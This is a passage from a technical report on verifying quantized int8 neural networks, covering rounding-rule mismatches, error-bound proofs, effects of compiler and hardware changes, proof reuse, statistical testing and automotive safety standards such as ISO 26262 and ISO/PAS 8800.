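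Some software has not followed a single rounding rule. Deakin (2024), in *Make quantization rounding consistent*, corrected an Arm routine that processed most values in one loop and those left over at the end in another. The loops broke ties differently, so 0.5 could become 0 or 1 depending on its position in the data. An encoding with a single rounding rule could not have matched that routine.

Even compile-time options that should leave the result unchanged can change it. Arm lists one for faster rescaling that should give bit-identical results, but notes that it caused differences with one combination of compiler and processor.

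Developers disagree on whether these rounding details matter. In a comment in Google's double-rounding code, a developer calls the tie rule "not important in practice", while a participant in *Rounding differences between TF and gemmlowp*, a discussion of an older Google library, insists on rounding ties away from zero. This fourth rule differs from rounding ties up only for negative numbers. The tie rule probably matters little for average accuracy, since a difference of one step rarely changes a decision, but a proof must also cover the rare cases where it does.

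On accelerators, the differences can be larger than those caused by rounding ties differently. In 2021, Google added a warning to the source code of ruy (Google, 2019) that its rescaling formula was not meant as a bit-exact standard. No single formula could run efficiently on all hardware, because some accelerators rescale in 32-bit floating point and others in 16-bit floating point, bfloat16 or 16-bit fixed point.

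Bfloat16 keeps only about eight significant bits. Suppose an accelerator did the whole rescaling step in this format. The sum 5,230 should become 5,230 · 0.0125 = 65.375, which is not close to a tie and rounds to 65. In bfloat16, however, the sum rounds to 5,216 and the factor to 0.012512. Their product, 65.26, rounds to 65.5 because bfloat16 values in this range are 0.5 apart, and the final result is 66.

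### Proofs that cover more than one rule

An engineer who does not know the exact rule can prove the property for several rules at once. EQV's rounding constraint forces ties up because its lower limit is strict. Relaxing it to

v − 0.5 ≤ z ≤ v + 0.5

lets the solver choose either neighbor at a tie, so the proof covers every tie rule. Widening both limits to 0.51 also covers double rounding in the int8 layer, because the first rounding is off by at most half a unit and the shift by six bits divides that error by 64. For 65.5, the solver then has to consider both 65 and 66. To include rounding down, the lower limit has to be v − 1.

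The solver may now find counterexamples that the actual chip would never produce, so this approach is less precise than the direct route. The loss of precision is small in the example network, where the output is at least 0.12 for all nine inputs under all three rules.

The error-bound route can do the equivalent by using the largest ε of any rule, here 0.095. The layer-by-layer calculation shown earlier already allows for an error of half a rounding step in each direction, so it covers all tie rules, but not rounding down, which can lose almost a whole step.

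It would be better to record the rounding rule in the model itself. This is possible in TOSA, a set of neural network operators for compilers. In *Enhance error_if and verify checks for RESCALE Op*, a change to the widely used open-source compiler project LLVM, TOSA's rescaling operator has an explicit rounding mode, and the compiler rejects double rounding if the multiplier is not a 32-bit number. A verifier could read the mode from the model, but the chip's code would still have to implement it correctly.

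Another solution avoids rounding. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained controllers for five simulated robot tasks and put them on an FPGA using a compiler that replaces rescaling with stored thresholds. For each sum, the chip outputs the number of thresholds that the sum reaches. For the example network with ties rounded up, the first three thresholds would be 8, 24 and 40, so a sum of 39 would give an output of 2 and a sum of 40 would give 3.

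This turns the rounding rule into a list of integers that the verifier and the chip can share, but the list takes up memory. A 3-bit value needs 7 thresholds and an 8-bit value needs 255, and the 8-bit controllers did not fit on the small FPGA that Kresse and Lampert used. Their controllers performed as well as the floating-point versions with only 2 or 3 bits for weights and internal values, though some needed more bits for their inputs.

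### Assumptions of the error-bound route

The error-bound route combines two proofs, and each may be correct while the combination is not. Four assumptions need checking.

**The input grids match.** The rule compares g(q) with f(x(q)), so x(q) must be the real input that the integer q stands for. In the example network, q stands for q/15, but the integer layer divides by 16. Using q/16 for f as well would give a largest deviation of 0.055 with ties rounded up. The correct value is 0.067, so the bound would be false.

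Converting the car's sensor readings to integers also requires rounding. Dividing a reading of 2.4905 by a scale of 0.02 gives exactly 124.525, which rounds to 125. In *QuantizeLinear*, the ONNX exchange format's standard definition of this step, the scale's data type determines the precision of the division unless the model specifies another. In 16-bit floating point, the quotient is 124.5, which rounds to 124 because ties go to the even neighbor.

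If the safety requirement refers to the physical reading, the proof about f has to cover the error from rounding the inputs as well as the readings themselves. Debbas and colleagues give each network its own input box, quantizing the corners of the real box to get the integer one. Because they analyse the two networks separately, their bound also covers the rounding error in the inputs.

**The calibrated ranges hold.** Engineers usually set each layer's range from sample data. Kresse and Lampert, for example, start from a high percentile of the observed values, which deliberately leaves some values outside the range, and then let training adjust it. The direct route includes the clamp in g, so it assumes nothing about how often clamping occurs, but an error bound has to cover any clamping on X.

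In the example network, f gives 0.36 and g gives 0.3125 at (15, 0), a deviation of 0.048. If the calibration data had never produced a first hidden value above 0.75, and the engineers had set the upper clamp there, the output of g would fall to 0.1875 and the deviation would more than triple to 0.173.

**The bound covers every operator.** QEBVerif and the method of Debbas and colleagues handle weighted sums followed by ReLUs. A camera network also adds, averages, resizes and joins layers. The two inputs to an int8 addition can have different scales, so the forum user's model of TensorFlow Lite rescales each input, adds them and rescales the result, rounding three times. An error bound that treats this addition as exact is too small. Both kinds of proof need a model of each operator, but an error-bound proof also needs a rule for how the operator changes the difference between the two networks.

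Fixed output scales can also matter. Google specifies a scale of 1/256 and a zero-point of −128 for softmax confidences, so the highest output, 127, represents 255/256, or 99.6%. If a guarantee applied only to confidences above 99.9%, a vehicle could not tell from this output whether it applied, and would have to use the scores before softmax.

**Both proofs cover the same inputs.** The bound ε = 0.067 is correct on the nine inputs around (9, 6) with ties rounded up, but the deviation reaches 0.152 on the larger set of 49 inputs used earlier. Combining a proof about f on the larger set with the bound from the smaller one is therefore invalid. This mistake is easy to make when different teams produce the two proofs, because each bound in the literature applies to one box, and a file that contains only the value of ε does not show which box it applies to.

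### Rounding inside the verifier

Most verifiers calculate in floating point, so rounding errors can make them report a lower bound of 0.150000001 when the true minimum of f is 0.149999999.

One remedy is outward rounding. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a verifier that computes a range for every result, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If a computer kept only two decimal places, the product 0.3 · 0.64 = 0.192 would become the range from 0.19 to 0.20. The true value stays inside the range however many operations follow.

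PyRAT offers this protection only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time, so a safety argument has to document which mode produced the proof. The protection makes the proof sound for f, which uses exact real arithmetic, but does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

MILP solvers add another source of error. They accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than a small tolerance, typically around one millionth, and they treat a variable as an integer if it is close enough to one. A large constant can magnify such an error, as M (here not the rescaling factor) does in the constraint y ≤ M · b, where b should be 0 when a neuron is off. If M is 100,000 and the solver accepts b = 0.000001, the neuron can output 0.1 instead of 0.

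The rounding constraint of Mistry and colleagues is also vulnerable to the solver's tolerance, because its constant c must stay below 1 by more than that tolerance. With their recommended value, the gap is 0.000015 at 8 bits, well above a tolerance of one millionth. At 10 bits, the gap is slightly smaller than the tolerance, so the solver could turn a whole number such as 13 into 12.

Both errors allow too many solutions, so they lead to false counterexamples, which engineers can catch by running the network. The solver's own rounding can produce a false proof if it makes the solver discard a region that contains a real counterexample. Bit-vector SMT solvers avoid this problem because they calculate exactly.

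The direct route offers some protection against small numerical errors in the solver because the network's outputs come in steps. To show that the example network's output never exceeds 0.6, a solver has to prove that h₁ + 3h₂ stays below 10. The total is always a whole number, so the engineer can ask for a proof that it never reaches 9.5. An error of one millionth in the final total would then make no difference, though errors earlier in the search could still matter.

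Murray, whose counterexamples to real-valued certificates appeared earlier in this report, addresses the verifier's rounding and the network's rounding together. One might try to make the certificates safe by assuming a larger L, the limit on how quickly a class's lead can shrink. This does not work, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the real-valued network and adds a second term:

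lead of the predicted class > L · r + deviation.

The deviation is a proved limit on how far rounding can move the lead for any input within r of the image. This applies the idea behind the error-bound route to floating point. The method also proves that no number overflows, because the usual rounding-error formulas fail if one does.

To find L, the certifier must compute how much each layer can stretch a vector. Murray does this in 64-bit floating point, which is much faster than exact fractions, and tracks the rounding errors so that the result is never too low. The certifier takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. The extra term eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements of the network in higher precision recovered most of those lost.

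Accounting for rounding can otherwise make a verifier almost useless. Murray compared the method with ERAN, another public verifier that covers floating-point execution. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's GPU version allowed so much for rounding that it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theory assumes that rounding ties go to the even neighbor, and it covers only floating-point networks. An int8 version would need a different and far larger deviation term.

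### Layers that stay in floating point

Many int8 networks contain some floating-point steps, which an exact integer model does not describe. In Kresse and Lampert's controllers, only the input conversion uses floating point. They left it that way because the right method depends on the sensor. The FPGA results also leave out the last step, a tanh function that limits the commands to between −1 and 1. A proof about the integer part would therefore need an assumption about its inputs and would not yet cover the final commands.

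If the floating-point step comes first, a wider input set can cover its errors. Suppose the conversion in the example network may be off by one step. The inputs then range from 7 to 11 and from 4 to 8, which makes 25 pairs instead of nine. The first hidden sum is at least 5 · 7 − 8 = 27. With rounding to the nearest integer, 27/16 ≈ 1.69 becomes 2, so the output is still at least 0.125. With rounding down, the output could drop to 0.0625.

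A floating-point layer in the middle of the network is harder to handle. The integer verifier has to either model the layer's arithmetic exactly or enclose its result in a range, which the later integer layers take as input. The error-bound route can treat the layer like any other and add its small rounding error to ε. But the order of additions in the layer may vary from run to run, a problem Szász and colleagues studied, so the bound has to hold for every order.

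### Verifying the code itself

The encoding may not match the program, so another option is to verify the program directly. Software verifiers can analyze C code, including its data types, shifts and overflows. The code also specifies the order of operations.

Manino and colleagues tested how well this works for neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contains a property, and they established in advance whether it holds, for instance by trying every input or by building the network so that the answer is known. They ran eight leading software verifiers with the settings their developers chose for the field's 2024 competition.

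On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Earlier research had found that software verifiers could prove two ways of multiplying matrices equivalent only for very small matrices.

One suspected cause was the standard math library, whose functions, such as tanh, return different exact values on different systems. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but the verification results barely improved.

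The benchmark uses floating-point code, so its figures do not directly measure int8 code. Integer code should be easier to verify in some respects because it has no floating-point rounding, but it still has a neural network's large sums and many branches. A production runtime is also much more complicated than a self-contained C file, because it may use hand-written processor instructions and several threads.

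Most software verifiers improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark came out, and more moderately after the second. The second version is now part of the annual software verification competition, which gives developers a reason to keep working on it. For now, software verifiers are better suited to checking one rescaling routine against a verifier's model of it than to checking a whole network.

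### Hardware that computes real numbers

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes changing the hardware instead. The chip would calculate with real numbers to whatever precision each decision needs, so a proof about f would apply to its results without an error bound.

Kushner and colleagues' method works from left to right, whereas ordinary addition starts with the last digit because carries move left. Their digits can be −1, 0 or 1, so later digits can correct earlier ones in either direction and the chip can output the leading digit first. It calculates further digits only when they are needed. The sign is often enough to determine whether a ReLU's result is 0. In the example network at (9, 6), the second hidden sum of f is −0.10, so the chip could stop as soon as the sign was determined.

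In one test network, the researchers counted how many blocks of digits, each an 8-bit floating-point number, the software version needed for each comparison.

| Type of layer | Comparisons | Average blocks | Most blocks | Needed more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | 5.29 million | 1.004 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Max pooling | 3.63 million | 1.229 | 1,151 | 18.3% |

Max pooling keeps the largest of several values, so it must compare numbers that may be almost equal. The very long calculations mostly came from values that were exactly equal, where computing more digits never shows which is larger. This would be a problem in a car, which needs every answer within a fixed time. A designer could limit the number of blocks, but would then need to prove that stopping early does no harm.

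Kushner and colleagues have finished the software, but it adds considerable overhead, and the hardware is still in development. Their approach would also require a new chip, so it does not help a manufacturer whose vehicles already have int8 accelerators.

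## What survives a change of compiler, runtime or chip

A proof about the integer network g covers one particular function, and that function depends on the toolchain. While a car model is on the road, its manufacturer may update the compiler, switch kernel libraries or move the same trained weights to a newer chip. The proof still applies only if g stays the same or the proof allowed for the change.

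### Adding the same numbers in a different order

A new compiler version may add a layer's products in a different order, for example to spread the work over more threads. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so this leaves g unchanged. This holds even if an intermediate total wraps around, as long as the final sum fits in the register.

The order does matter if an intermediate total saturates, meaning the processor caps it at the largest number the register can hold. Many x86 processors, the type in most PCs, have a fast instruction that multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in pairs and caps each sum at 32,767. Suppose the products are 20,000, 20,000, −15,000 and 0, which add up to 25,000. If the instruction pairs the first with the second, it caps their sum of 40,000 at 32,767, and the total is 17,767. If it pairs the first with the third, the two sums are 5,000 and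 20,000, and the total is correct.

ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX networks, had this overflow problem on x86 processors without the newer VNNI instructions. *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix*, a change to its source code, added an option to use a safe multiplication when the weights are large enough to cause overflow. The option was off by default, so the same model file and runtime could compute different functions on PCs with and without VNNI. Car accelerators have their own instructions, but an engineer who first checks a network on a PC could be misled.

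According to Intel's OpenVINO manual page *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, the only way to detect saturation is to compare results from a processor that has the problem with results from one that does not. But a proof can rule saturation out from the weights alone. With inputs of at most 255, a pair's sum stays in range if its positive weights add up to at most 128 and its negative weights to at least −128. OpenVINO's workaround uses 7-bit weights, which lie between −64 and 63, so they always meet this condition.

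### Changes that alter the integer function

Compilers often fuse layers, computing several steps together without storing the 8-bit values in between. In the kernel library oneDNN, fused operations run in 32-bit floating point, so they can keep a fraction that separate layers would have rounded off.

A compiler could invalidate a proof about the example network by fusing its two layers and no longer rounding the hidden values. When the first input is 10 and the second is 5, 6 or 7, the original network always outputs 0.1875, while the fused network outputs 0.176, 0.172 and 0.168 respectively. The original network therefore meets a requirement that the output be at least 0.18 for these inputs, but the fused network doesn't, even though its arithmetic has one fewer rounding error. Moving a requantization step elsewhere in the network can have the same effect.

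New calibration data also changes g, because it changes the scales. Raising the output scale of the int8 layer at the start of this report from 0.016 to 0.017 would change the result from 1.056 to 1.054 and the upper clamp from 4.08 to about 4.34. A new chip can require requantizing the network. ONNX Runtime's *docs(quantization): clarify CPU parameter recommendations* gives different quantization settings for x86 processors with VNNI, x86 processors without it and ARM processors.

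A kernel can also round differently after an update, as the previous section showed, or contain a mistake. One fix to ONNX Runtime stops it from choosing the wrong int8 multiplication routine on three types of x86 processor and repairs two faulty routines. All of these faults affected processors with newer instructions, so a hardware upgrade could have introduced an error.

Two runtimes can produce very different outputs from the same int8 network. *Incorrect inference results for prequantized model*, a post on the TVM compiler's forum, compares the outputs of an int8 version of the image classifier MobileNetV2 in TVM and ONNX Runtime. Of the 1,000 outputs, 930 differed, by up to 2.56. The printed outputs are all multiples of 0.160, so the largest difference was 16 quantization steps. A different rule for rounding ties in the last layer would explain only one step. The rest must have built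 up in earlier layers or come from a bug. The top five classes were similar in both runtimes, but in a different order.

### What each route has to redo

The table shows what happens to each proof if engineers have proved it for only one version of the integer network.

| Change | Direct proof about g | Proof about f | Error bound ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer sums in a new order, without saturation | stands | stands | stands |
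| New rounding rule | rerun | stands | recompute |
| Fused layers or moved requantization | rerun | stands | recompute |
| New scales or weight widths | rerun | stands | recompute |
| Retrained weights | rerun | rerun | recompute |

Before rerunning anything, engineers can check whether g has changed by comparing the old and new versions of each operation on every possible input. Running both versions of the network on test images is not enough. Requantization takes a single 32-bit sum, so there are at most 4.3 billion cases for each rescaling factor, and a neuron with 784 inputs can produce only about 51 million different sums. An int8 addition of two values has 65,536 possible input pairs. If the old and new routines agree in every case, and the compiler has kept the same layers, scales and weights, the direct proof still holds.

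If g has changed, the error-bound route usually requires less rework, because the proof about f remains valid and a fast analysis such as QEBVerif's can recompute ε for a small network in seconds. But if the new ε is larger than the margin in the old proof, engineers have to prove a stricter property, which f may not satisfy.

### An error bound that outlasts updates

Engineers can avoid recomputing ε if they derive it from a limit on each rounding error rather than from the behavior of one kernel. Murray does this for floating point, assuming only that each operation rounds correctly. The error in each result is then at most a fixed fraction of the exact value, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit floating point. Extremely small results need a separate allowance. Some runtimes replace them with 0, but covering those runtimes changes only the constants in the bound.

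For an integer network, the corresponding limit is the half step already used for rounding to the nearest integer, or one full step if the kernel may round to either neighboring integer. The layer-by-layer calculation then gives an ε that holds for every kernel within the limit. The same ε also covers a fused layer that skips the rounding, because its rounding error is 0, provided that the clamp it also skips would not have changed the value.

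The class can also include new scales. To cover them, the calculation assumes that every weight could be off by half a step, instead of using each weight's known error. The bound then applies to any conversion whose steps are no larger than those assumed, as long as no value leaves its range.

For the 8-bit version of the example network, f is at least 0.164 on the small box around (0.6, 0.4). The output of g must be at least 0.15, which leaves a margin of 0.014 for the difference between f and g.

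| What the bound covers | ε | Guaranteed minimum of g |
|---|---|---|
| One conversion, any rounding to the nearest integer | 0.0055 | 0.1585 |
| One conversion, rounding to either neighboring integer | 0.0078 | 0.1562 |
| Any conversion with steps of at most 1/64, rounding to either neighboring integer | 0.0135 | 0.1505 |

All three bounds prove the property, but the last leaves almost no margin. In the 4-bit network, allowing a full rounding step instead of half a step would alone add 0.031 to ε, more than twice the margin. The increase is greater in deeper networks, because the larger allowance applies at every layer and the calculation cannot assume that errors cancel out.

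A direct proof that covers several rounding rules, as in the previous section, still depends on the integer weights and scales, so it no longer applies after recalibration.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

Parts of a proof may still apply when the whole proof no longer does. In the 4-bit example network, the output is at least 0.125 whenever the first hidden value is at least 2. This remains true if a new kernel changes only the rounding in the hidden layer, so the verifier just has to check that the first hidden value is still at least 2 on the nine inputs. The previous section showed that it is, even if the kernel rounds down.

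Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, automated this idea in a tool called FANC. While verifying the original network, FANC builds templates, which are boxes of values in a middle layer for which the rest of the network provably satisfies the property. For a modified network, FANC widens each template slightly and checks once that the rest of the new network still satisfies the property for the values inside. It then analyses each input set only as far as the middle layer. If the result lies inside a template, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the analysis continues to the output.

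On networks with quantized weights, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as verifying from scratch, with a median of 1.55. For int8 weights, the speed-up ranged from none to 3.9 times, not counting the time to create the templates. FANC works best when one image needs many related checks, such as whether changing any of its 729 two-by-two patches can alter the predicted digit. It saved no time overall for the usual robustness property, in which every pixel may change slightly, because there are too few checks per template.

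*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later tool, IVAN, which speeds up complete verifiers that split a hard problem into cases. IVAN saves the tree of cases from the old proof, removes splits that helped little and starts the new proof from what remains. In the paper's small example, starting from scratch takes nine bound calculations, reusing the tree takes five and reusing the pruned tree takes three.

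| Networks | Speed-up with int16 weights | Speed-up with int8 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Five MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 1.9 to 4.4 times | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 times | 3.1 times |

Int8 quantization changes the weights more than int16 does, so less of the old proof still applies. For one int8 classifier, reusing the tree from the old proof without pruning it made verification slower than starting from scratch.

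Ugare and colleagues also proved when an old tree is certain to work. If only the last layer's weights change, it is enough that

size of the change ≤ margin of the old proof / largest size of the last hidden layer's output.

This applies to a property of a single output, and size means the square root of the sum of squares. For the example network and a limit of 0.15, the margin is 0.014 and the hidden output has a size of at most 0.733, so the output weights may change by up to 0.019. Rounding them to 8 bits changes them by 0.004, which keeps the guarantee, but rounding to 4 bits changes them by 0.071, so the guarantee no longer applies.

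Neither tool reuses a proof about g. FANC converts the int8 weights back to floating point before the calculation, and IVAN's analysis does not include rounding between layers. Both could still help the error-bound route if engineers choose a real-valued model that already has the rounded weights. The bound ε then has to cover only the remaining rounding and clamping. However, each new weight format requires another proof about the real-valued model, which IVAN could shorten.

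Fusing layers is a harder case because it changes the network's architecture. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) says that incremental verification requires the same architecture and similar parameters. Other methods reuse work only within one network. For example, the method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot occur, then skips them when a later query covers a smaller part of the same input set. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

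Reuse can also waste time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested templates on up to 750,000 questions per network, all about changes to a limited number of pixels. An existing strategy with templates at fixed layers ranged from 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification to 14% slower. The strategy did badly when different questions left different ReLUs undecided, because a template wide enough to cover them all was too imprecise to prove anything. The paper's tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample questions and drops the templates if they are unlikely to help. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the existing strategy.

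### Testing the compiled model statistically

Engineers can also test the deployed model without modeling its arithmetic. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and compiled models on the same random inputs and counts how often their decisions differ, to decide whether the probability p of a difference is below a chosen threshold. A fixed number of tests without a failure can be misleading. If p were 1%, 100 random tests would find no difference 37% of the time.

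ProCerDCL therefore keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough or it reaches a limit. It returns "yes" if p is at most the threshold, "no" if p exceeds the threshold by more than a set amount, and "none" if the evidence is too weak for either answer. The user also sets the permitted probability of a wrong "yes" or "no", normally 1% each.

Li and colleagues compared 32-bit models with versions compiled by TorchInductor and TensorRT. They used 21 classification tasks with 20 inputs each, random variations around every input, and a threshold of one in 1,000. Of the 840 checks, 817 returned "yes", 19 "none" and 4 "no". A typical check needed about 13,000 random inputs.

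The method also caught two real compiler bugs. One made TensorRT use a cruder form of interpolation than the model specified, which changed 52 of 10,000 ordinary test predictions. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version around all 30 images it checked and accepted the repaired version around all of them. The second bug, in a 16-bit floating-point vision transformer, changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions, yet ProCerDCL accepted the faulty version around 3 of 30 images. Those verdicts were correct because the bug had no effect near those images, but they did not show that the model was badly broken elsewhere.

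The researchers also tested real TensorRT int8 engines, but for a different property, noise tolerance. They looked for the largest amount of random noise that rarely changes the int8 model's decision, and got a usable answer for 199 of 200 images. This test does not measure how often the int8 and original models disagree on the same noisy image.

A "yes" from ProCerDCL is weaker than a proof because it permits rare failures. The 8-bit example network has 1,225 possible inputs in the small box. If exactly one of them caused a violation, the probability of drawing it would be 0.0008, so "yes" would be correct at a threshold of 0.001 even though the network could not be proved safe. The verdict also has a small chance of being wrong and, like SimCert's bounds, applies only to the distribution from which the inputs are drawn.

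Like a direct proof, the verdict applies to only one configuration. TensorRT selects its kernels based on how many images it processes at once. When Li and colleagues switched from 256 images at a time to one, 4 of 25,088 decisions changed in one test and 1 of 25,600 in another. A car that processes one frame at a time would need its own test, and any change to the model or toolchain requires new samples.

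Such a test is still useful after an update because it is fast and covers the compiled code as it runs. ProCerDCL accepts any yes-or-no definition of a violation, so engineers could define one as any output that differs from f by more than ε. A single violation would disprove the old bound, but a "yes" from the test would not prove that the bound still holds.

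## What automotive standards ask of such evidence

The proofs described so far concern a network, but a safety assessor has to judge the whole car. For road vehicles, two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers usually call ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends ISO 26262 for AI.

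In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO says that it cannot give detailed requirements because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. Each manufacturer instead has to write an assurance argument, a structured set of claims and evidence that the risk in its own project is acceptable. A proof by either route can be part of that evidence, and the assessor has to decide how much of the argument it supports.

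### Where an int8 network belongs

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to software that estimates a battery's charge. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the AI models in it, while ISO 26262 covers everything else, including AI components that are not models.

An int8 network has parts on both sides of this line. Its weights and scales are part of the model, while the kernel library that multiplies them is ordinary software. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore probably covers the claim that the integer network g is safe, and ISO 26262 probably covers the claim that the chip's code computes g.

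ISO also separates output insufficiencies of an AI system from systematic errors and random hardware errors. The deviation caused by a correct conversion looks like an output insufficiency, while a programming mistake in a kernel is a systematic error. An error bound ε is meant to cover the conversion deviation, and it covers the programming mistake only if the faulty kernel stays within the bound.

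### Formal verification and back-to-back tests

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, D being the strictest. For many steps, the standard lists several methods and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each level. According to MathWorks, which makes software for designing control systems, formal verification is one of the methods listed for checking the software architecture and the design and code of individual software units. A manufacturer can therefore offer a proof as evidence but does not have to.

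Another listed method is the back-to-back test, in which engineers run a model and the code derived from it on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools, reports that ISO recommends this test at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D, where applicable. MathWorks suggests running the test in software for generated C code and on the processor for compiled object code. The processor test is especially important for an int8 network, because a PC may saturate or round differently from the vehicle's chip.

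These entries don't mention neural networks or quantization, so engineers have to decide which function counts as "the model". If they choose g, the outputs must agree in every bit. If they choose the real-valued model f, the test needs a tolerance because the outputs will almost never agree exactly.

This choice affects which faults the test can find. In the example network at (9, 6), f gives 0.192 and a correct chip gives 0.125. Suppose a faulty kernel produces 3 instead of 2 for the first hidden value, so the output is 0.1875. An exact comparison with g exposes the fault. A comparison with f and a tolerance of 0.071 accepts the wrong output, because it is closer to f than the correct output is.

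This result is acceptable under the error-bound route, since the proof allows any output within 0.071 of f. But the same fault may cause a larger deviation at an untested input, so engineers who use this route would still benefit from comparing the chip with g.

### Confidence in software tools

ISO 26262 is stricter about tools. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, explains the rules from the point of view of a chip maker. They apply to every software tool that engineers use to develop the system, and they start with two ratings:

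- Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could affect the safety of the finished product, and TI1 if it could not.
- Tool error detection ranges from TD1, where engineers can be highly confident of noticing or preventing a wrong output, to TD3, where they cannot.

The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI2 and TD3 gets TCL3, the most demanding level, while one with TI2 and TD1 gets TCL1. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification whatever the ASIL, but tools at TCL1 don't.

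The converter that quantizes a network clearly affects safety, because its output goes into the car. A proof can help reveal its mistakes. Suppose the converter stores the example network's first weight as 3 instead of 5. At (8, 7), the first hidden sum drops to 3 · 8 − 7 = 17, which rescales and rounds to 1, and the output falls to 0.0625. A direct proof that the output is at least 0.12 would then fail and return a counterexample. An error-bound proof would also fail, because the deviation from f would be 0.102.

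This only works if the verifier reads the weights from the converted file. If an engineer types in the intended weights instead, both proofs succeed and the mistake stays in the car. Neither proof can reveal a mistake that the compiler makes later.

The verifier needs a rating as well. According to Guo, a simulator has a low impact if engineers use it for quick checks and do the verification on the hardware, but a high impact if its results replace some hardware tests. By the same reasoning, a verifier is rated TI2 whenever the safety argument relies on its result. A false "proved" looks the same as a true one, so the detection rating would probably be TD3 and the confidence level TCL3.

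For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, ISO highly recommends either validating the tool or developing it according to a safety standard. Most neural network verifiers began as research software, so validation is the more realistic option. The benchmarks with known answers in VNN-COMP and NeuroCodeBench would be a good start. Many verifiers are open source, which Guo considers a difficulty because nobody guarantees their quality, but also a help because users can inspect and validate the code.

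The error-bound route usually needs two such tools, one for the proof about f and one for ε, but verifiers for real-valued networks have had far more public testing than those for integer networks. On either route, a second verifier with independently written code would make a wrong verdict easier to notice and might justify a better detection rating.

Guo also describes avoiding qualification by training and testing on so many more images that an error would be very likely to show up. This is reasonable for a training tool whose mistakes affect many images, but less convincing for a compiler that changes how ties round, since that may alter the decision on very few images.

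Guo's account of simulators also suggests how to connect g to the chip. Bit-accurate simulators reproduce the hardware's results but may run slowly, and faster functional simulators may be less accurate. Engineers can justify relying on a simulator by comparing it with the hardware in an equivalence study. A direct proof needs the same kind of study for the verifier's model of g, whose outputs must match the chip's exactly.

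### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires before deployment

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 and applies them to a network that detects traffic signs. Under the requirement closest to quantization, manufacturers must identify differences between an AI system's development environment and the one in which it runs. They must also evaluate how these differences might affect the safety requirements and, if necessary, take countermeasures.

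A proved ε fits this requirement well because it limits the difference directly. A direct proof shows that the safety requirement holds without measuring the difference. Either could reasonably satisfy an assessor, but this requirement does not call for a proof. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) proposes a back-to-back performance analysis for the same purpose, using the company's own software.

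ISO gives further guidance in an informative annex, which adds no requirements. The final draft has about a page on the target environment, with headings that include the optimization of parameters and the analysis of differences. Quantization would fit under both, but it appears in none of the published document's headings, nor in the requirements that Hawkins lists. These provisions set no permitted deviation and give no preference to either exact or approximate evidence.

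One reason may be that the focus of safety work under ISO/PAS 8800 moves from the implementation to the data and tools, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes. Quantization is mostly an implementation matter, although the tools carry it out.

The document sets firmer requirements for testing. Manufacturers must test each AI component that can run by itself, and then the integrated system, so neither verification route can replace testing. Each component test needs a pass/fail criterion, and the tests must adequately cover the specified input space.

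A proof could contribute more to another requirement, which is to provide evidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. Tests are weak evidence that these are absent, as the hidden behavior in Szász and colleagues' classifiers showed. A proof is stronger evidence, but only for the property it states and the arithmetic it models.

### Revisions under way

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has since abandoned two preliminary projects. On October 7, 2026, it registered two new ones, this time for International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI.

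ISO plans to leave requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. Any provisions specific to quantization will probably appear in those parts. Both current projects are still at an early stage.

Two technical reports might offer practical guidance sooner, although technical reports do not set requirements. They are *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. DIN lists both as projects that began in June 2026.

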